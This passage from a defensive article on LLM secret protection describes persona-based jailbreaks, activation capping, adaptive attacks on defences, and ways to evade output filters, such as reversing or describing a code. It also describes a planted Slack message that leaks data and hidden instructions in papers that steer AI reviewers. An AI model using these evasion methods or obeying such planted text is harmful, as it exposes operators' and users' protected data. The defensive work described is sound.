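Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis, with v scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 5. At a position of 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At a position of 2, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3 units of v, which raises the position to 5 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Ordinary steering, in contrast, changes the activations at every token, even when the model is already behaving as the Assistant.

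The researchers chose τ using 912,000 samples of models answering as themselves or as other characters. They tried several thresholds and got the best balance of safety and ability at the 25th percentile, the value below which a quarter of the samples fell. Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

These settings reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The uncapped rates ranged from 65% to 88% across the study's three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave rates of about 26% to 35%. The models scored essentially as well on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better with some settings.

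In one conversation, a user asked Qwen to play a broker who supplied information for insider trading. Without capping, Qwen played the part and gave unethical advice. With capping, it still played the part but suggested lawful alternatives or refused, which is the kind of behaviour a developer would want.

The experiments tested whether models produce harmful content, not whether they reveal protected information. They also left persona stability and role-play freedom largely unmeasured, because none of the four ability tests required the model to play a character. Capping might, for example, make a company's pirate assistant sound like a consultant. The cap could also miss a shift along the compliant direction that Zhong and Li found, because such a shift hardly changes a model's position on the Assistant Axis.

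Activation capping requires access to a model's internals, so most companies that use a commercial model can't apply it. Lu and colleagues consider putting it into regular use an open problem.

### Attackers who adapt and users who meet refusals

An attacker who knew about activation capping could choose a persona close to the Assistant, such as a consultant reviewing the company's procedures, which would leave the cap little to correct. Other defences have similar weaknesses, and testing with a fixed list of attacks will not reveal them.

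*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined this problem on a larger scale, adapting attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompts, training methods and filters. The attacks got past most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The study did not single out personas or secrets, but there is no obvious reason why a confidentiality rule would be harder to get around than the defences it broke. Damianakis and Psounis also mention attack programs that use reinforcement learning to defeat defences trained into a model.

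Developers have largely accepted this conclusion. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and planned to train them against stronger ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, researchers now broadly agree that prompt injection can be contained but not solved, and both OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said so since late 2025. Better training and wording are still worthwhile because they make each attempt less likely to succeed, but they do not justify relying on the model alone to protect something valuable.

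Making a model more suspicious also hurts users, mainly honest ones. In the password experiment by Sam and colleagues, GPT-4o's secrecy was perfect, but the fictional template made it turn away most users who had the right password. A developer who looked only at secrecy would have missed this problem.

The balance depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the travel company's assistant has 100,000 conversations a month, of which 5,000 include harmless role-play and 20 are attempts to get the staff code. A defence that wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless requests disappoints 100 customers to stop at most 20 attackers. That may be too many wrong refusals to justify protecting a discount code, but few enough to easily justify protecting medical records. The company can reduce wrong refusals by having the assistant withhold the code in every role but otherwise play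 a waiter, a pirate or a disgruntled clerk as asked.

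## Protecting the information outside the model

The travel company put the staff code in the system prompt so that the assistant could recognise it when an employee typed it in. An ordinary web server can do this check instead, and role-play doesn't work on a server. If the company moves the check there, the assistant no longer needs the code.

### The travel assistant without the code

In the reworked version, employees log in through the staff portal, and the server records which account each session belongs to. The system prompt still contains the cheerful persona and the public offers. It also describes a tool that lets the model ask the server to apply the staff discount to the current booking. When an employee asks for the discount, four things happen:

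1. The model sends the request to the server, with no name, code or reason attached.
2. The server looks up the session and checks that the account belongs to a current employee and that the booking qualifies.
3. The server takes 30% off the price or leaves it unchanged, and returns only the result.
4. The model passes the result on to the employee.

Suppose a customer now asks the model to play the bored clerk. The model may play the role and agree to read out the code, but its context contains no code, so it can only invent one, which the checkout will reject. If the customer claims to be the regional manager and the model accepts the claim, it can still only send the same request, which the server will refuse because the session belongs to a customer.

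In the old design, a stranger got the discount if a single attempt to persuade the model succeeded, so his chances grew with every attempt. More attempts don't improve his chances in the new design, because the outcome depends on the account and the booking. It also no longer matters whether an attempt would have worked through role adherence, self-perception or mistaken authority.

This works only if the server ignores any information about the user that comes from the model. If the tool accepted an employee number from the model, a customer could type an employee's number into the chat and get the discount.

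Web developers solved a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a user types database commands into a form. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes the solution, prepared statements. The developer writes the query in advance with placeholders for the user's data, so the data cannot change the query. Language models have no equally reliable boundary between instructions and data, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that security researcher Ariel Fogel considers the problem unsolved. The discount tool puts such a boundary outside the model, so the model can trigger the request but not rewrite it.

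Even when protected information is kept outside the model, a user can still persuade the model to make promises. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe a Chevrolet dealership's sales bot that was told in 2023 to agree with anything the customer said, and then accepted one dollar for a new Tahoe as a "legally binding offer". The travel company's server would not carry out a promise like that, but the company might still have to deal with an angry customer.

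### What the official guidance assumes

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. If a leaked prompt gives an attacker access, the underlying mistake was storing credentials in it or leaving authorisation to the model. Attackers can also work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and seeing what it refuses.

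The August 2026 edition replaced this entry with a broader one, Hidden Context Exposure, which also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and other material that the application puts in the context without showing it to the user. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the new entry's advice to assume that attackers can discover all of this. The travel company should therefore expect customers to learn that a staff discount exists.

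Even a harmless-looking label can be exploited if the application trusts it. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a support bot whose prompt routes customers with the tier label GOLD_42A to a premium service. An attacker who extracts the label can pose as one of those customers. If the server looked up each customer's tier from their login, the label would be useless to the attacker.

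Prompt injection remains first on OWASP's 2026 list. Practitioners' votes determine three quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 recorded incidents determine the rest. According to Invicti, prompt injection would have fallen outside the top ten if only the incidents had counted. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop prompt injection, which leaves fewer successful attacks to reach public databases. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean successful attacks are rare.

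Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP tells developers to assume someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. This advice doesn't depend on exactly where prompt injection ranks on OWASP's list of LLM risks. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, also calls for enforceable controls on what these systems can access, decide and do (OWASP, 2026).

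Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also regard prompt injection as a problem that developers can contain but not solve. OpenAI's view carries some weight because the company developed instruction hierarchy training and has a commercial interest in its success.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues draw three lessons for developers from their audit of 363 models. The first is to keep anything the company would not want users to see out of the system prompt, however firmly the prompt protects it. The second is to enforce important behaviour outside the model, because a persona or policy in the prompt may not hold. The third is not to let a language model judge make consequential decisions alone. The audit's results directly support the first lesson, but the other two rest more on reasoning because the audit did not test filters, judges or other defences.

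### Limiting what reaches the model

A developer can keep secrets out of the prompt by checking each line of a draft for anything the company wouldn't want a customer to read, and moving it to the server. This review can miss secrets that enter the context later, such as in a retrieved document or an error message. Some rules will become known whatever the developer does. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Knowing the limit helps an attacker get around it only if the bank's software doesn't enforce it.

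An assistant that answers questions about bookings needs some private data. To protect that data, the server identifies the logged-in user, decides which records that person may see, and gives the model only those. In the access-control test by Fazlija and colleagues, the models had to apply the access rule themselves and often failed. If software had applied the rule first, the model would not have had a colleague's salary to reveal to a user with no right to see it.

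This measure fails if the permissions are too broad, or if the application carries one customer's data into another's conversation. It also doesn't stop an outsider from working through a legitimate user's session. In a 2024 case that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list, a message planted in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI assistant leak data from a user's private channels through a link. The user was allowed to see that data, so checking their permissions would not have prevented the leak.

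According to Damianakis and Psounis, security practitioners assume that nothing the model does can make an agent safe if the agent has private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. The application has to remove one of the three. For example, a travel assistant that reads hotel reviews on the open web should not also have both customers' passport details and permission to open any link. OWASP recommends dividing such work among several agents, each with only the access it needs.

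Some newer designs, such as CaMeL, control where an agent's data can go regardless of what the model does. They guarantee protection only against attacks on the flow of data and commands, and the model may still mistake data for instructions. For example, a planted hotel review might not extract a user's passport details, but it could cause the model to write a misleading summary of the hotel.

A login check verifies a user's identity with evidence that a chat message can't provide, such as a password and a one-time code. It should admit a real regional manager and keep out an impostor. If the manager is locked out, he has to use the company's recovery procedure, which is inconvenient but safer than granting access based on what he tells a chatbot.

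Login checks fail when someone steals a password, finds an unlocked computer or persuades the help desk to reset an account. They also don't reveal what an employee intends to do, so a real employee could still use the staff discount to book a friend's holiday.

### Screening what comes out

If a secret has to stay in the context, software can check each reply before the user sees it. The simplest filter blocks any reply that contains an exact copy of the secret. This filter would have blocked every disclosure in the 363-model audit, including those produced by requests for translation, because the audit counted only exact copies. But an attacker who faced this filter would ask for the secret in another form, which the attacker in the audit had no reason to do.

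Suppose the staff code is HARBOUR30. The table compares an exact filter with one that ignores case, spaces and punctuation.

| What the model writes | Exact filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| HARBOUR30 | Blocked | Blocked |
| h-a-r-b-o-u-r 3 0 | Missed | Blocked |
| 03RUOBRAH | Missed | Missed |
| The place where ships dock, then thirty | Missed | Missed |
| One character in each of nine replies | Missed | Missed |

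A developer can add a rule for reversed text and another that checks the whole conversation, but neither would catch the description in the fourth row, which doesn't contain the string in any order. Looser rules also block more harmless replies. If the code were just HARBOUR, a filter that ignored case would stop the assistant from recommending a walk by the harbour in Lisbon.

The filter also has to check what the model sends to its tools. Three models in the audit first disclosed the code when asked to save their instructions to a file through a tool call. A filter that checks only chat replies might miss such a disclosure.

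A filter can confirm a guess. If a user asks the assistant to repeat various words and the filter removes only the reply with HARBOUR30, the user has learned the code. The audit found a similar partial leak through refusals in MiMo-V2.6-Pro. SecureFlag recommends limiting how quickly users can send requests, which slows this kind of probing.

Even an imperfect filter can help. Suppose a model discloses the code in 2% of attempts and the filter misses 10% of those disclosures. The chance of a leak per attempt falls to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one leak in 100 independent attempts falls from about 87% to 18%. An attacker can undo this by finding a form of the code that the filter always misses. If that form is the code written backwards, and the model also discloses it in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one leak returns to about 87%.

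A second model can judge whether each reply reveals the secret. It may recognise the reversed code or the description of a harbour. But persona framing can also affect the judge indirectly, because the user influences the replies it reads. For example, the user could get the first model to add a note that the security team has approved the disclosure, or to put the real code in a story that the judge takes for harmless fiction.

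Zoppi Serpa and colleagues discuss this weakness in their third lesson, though their examples are paper reviews, job applications and legal verdicts. They cite researchers at 14 universities who added invisible text to their own papers instructing AI tools used in peer review to give a positive review. A judge that screens replies can be manipulated in a similar way.

The company can reduce the risk by asking the judge one narrow question and allowing only a yes or no answer. The judge may need to be given the code to detect it, but it can't repeat the code in a yes or no answer. An exact filter should block the code even if the judge approves the reply. A judge from a different model family may also help, since the same trick is probably more likely to fool two similar models.

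### Detecting the framing in what comes in

An input detector checks whether the user's message looks like an attack. Some detectors examine only the text. Others, as Damianakis and Psounis describe, use the model's activations or attention, which a company that rents a commercial model usually can't access.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The travel company has 100,000 conversations a month, 20 of which are attempts to get the code. A detector that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations would flag 19 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The honest customers flagged would probably include many who were only using role-play to practise ordering dinner.

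The company therefore shouldn't end every conversation that the detector flags. It could turn off sensitive tools for the rest of the session and let the role-play continue. OWASP's *2. Input threats* describes choosing responses to detections in advance and keeping enough records to investigate a suspicious series of events. A customer who proposes a careless clerk, then an auditor and then a maintenance mode is more suspicious than one who proposes only the clerk.

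A detector for persona framing also misses extraction attempts that don't use a persona, such as a polite request to translate the protected information. It is even less useful against claims of authority, because it can detect that someone claims to be the regional manager but can't verify the claim.

### When the model has to know

An assistant that changes a customer's flight may need her passport number. Telling her the number is not a leak, so the main danger comes from other people and from text they plant in material the assistant reads. The application can protect the number by fetching it only when the task requires it, restricting where the model can send it, and asking her to confirm before it is sent.

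How much protection an assistant needs depends on how much harm a leak could do. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out that a leaked API key lets a thief run up charges on the owner's account, and that a leaked password to a customer database could lead to a data breach. A company can cancel a key or password once it notices the theft, but it can't make a patient's diagnosis private again. An assistant that has to read medical records to summarise them therefore still needs strict limits on access and output.

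Other assistants have to keep information from their own users. A sales assistant, for example, might have a minimum price for a holiday. The server could store this price and return only whether an offer is high enough, but a customer could then find it by trial and error. If it is one of 512 whole-dollar amounts, nine offers are enough, since each answer halves the range. Limiting the number of offers, or making an accepted offer binding, would prevent this. If the model needs the minimum to bargain well, the company has to rely on prompt wording, training and an output filter. A leak would cost the company some profit on the sale, which may be an acceptable risk.

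In OpenAI's example of a maths tutor, leaving the solution out of the prompt may not protect it, because a capable model can solve a ninth-grade problem by itself. The remaining protection is mostly the tutor's persona and the instruction to give hints. A failure usually spoils one exercise.

Games can often keep a secret out of the model's context until the player is meant to discover it. In the study by Shiomi and colleagues, the nobleman John knew about his connection to the Shadow Council from the start. The game's software could instead add this fact to his context only after the player had found a certain letter. Until then, players couldn't persuade John to reveal it because he wouldn't know it. But he also couldn't deliberately hint at the connection or lie about it consistently, so a writer might give him a few clues and a cover story.

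If the plot requires a character to know the secret from the beginning, a well-written persona and an output filter may be enough. A leak spoils a surprise for one player, or for many if that player posts it online. Some games, such as *Cracking Aegis*, are designed to let a persuasive player succeed. A prize for extracting the secret would justify stronger protection. Other players' messages and payment details should never be in the character's context, because no plot requires them.
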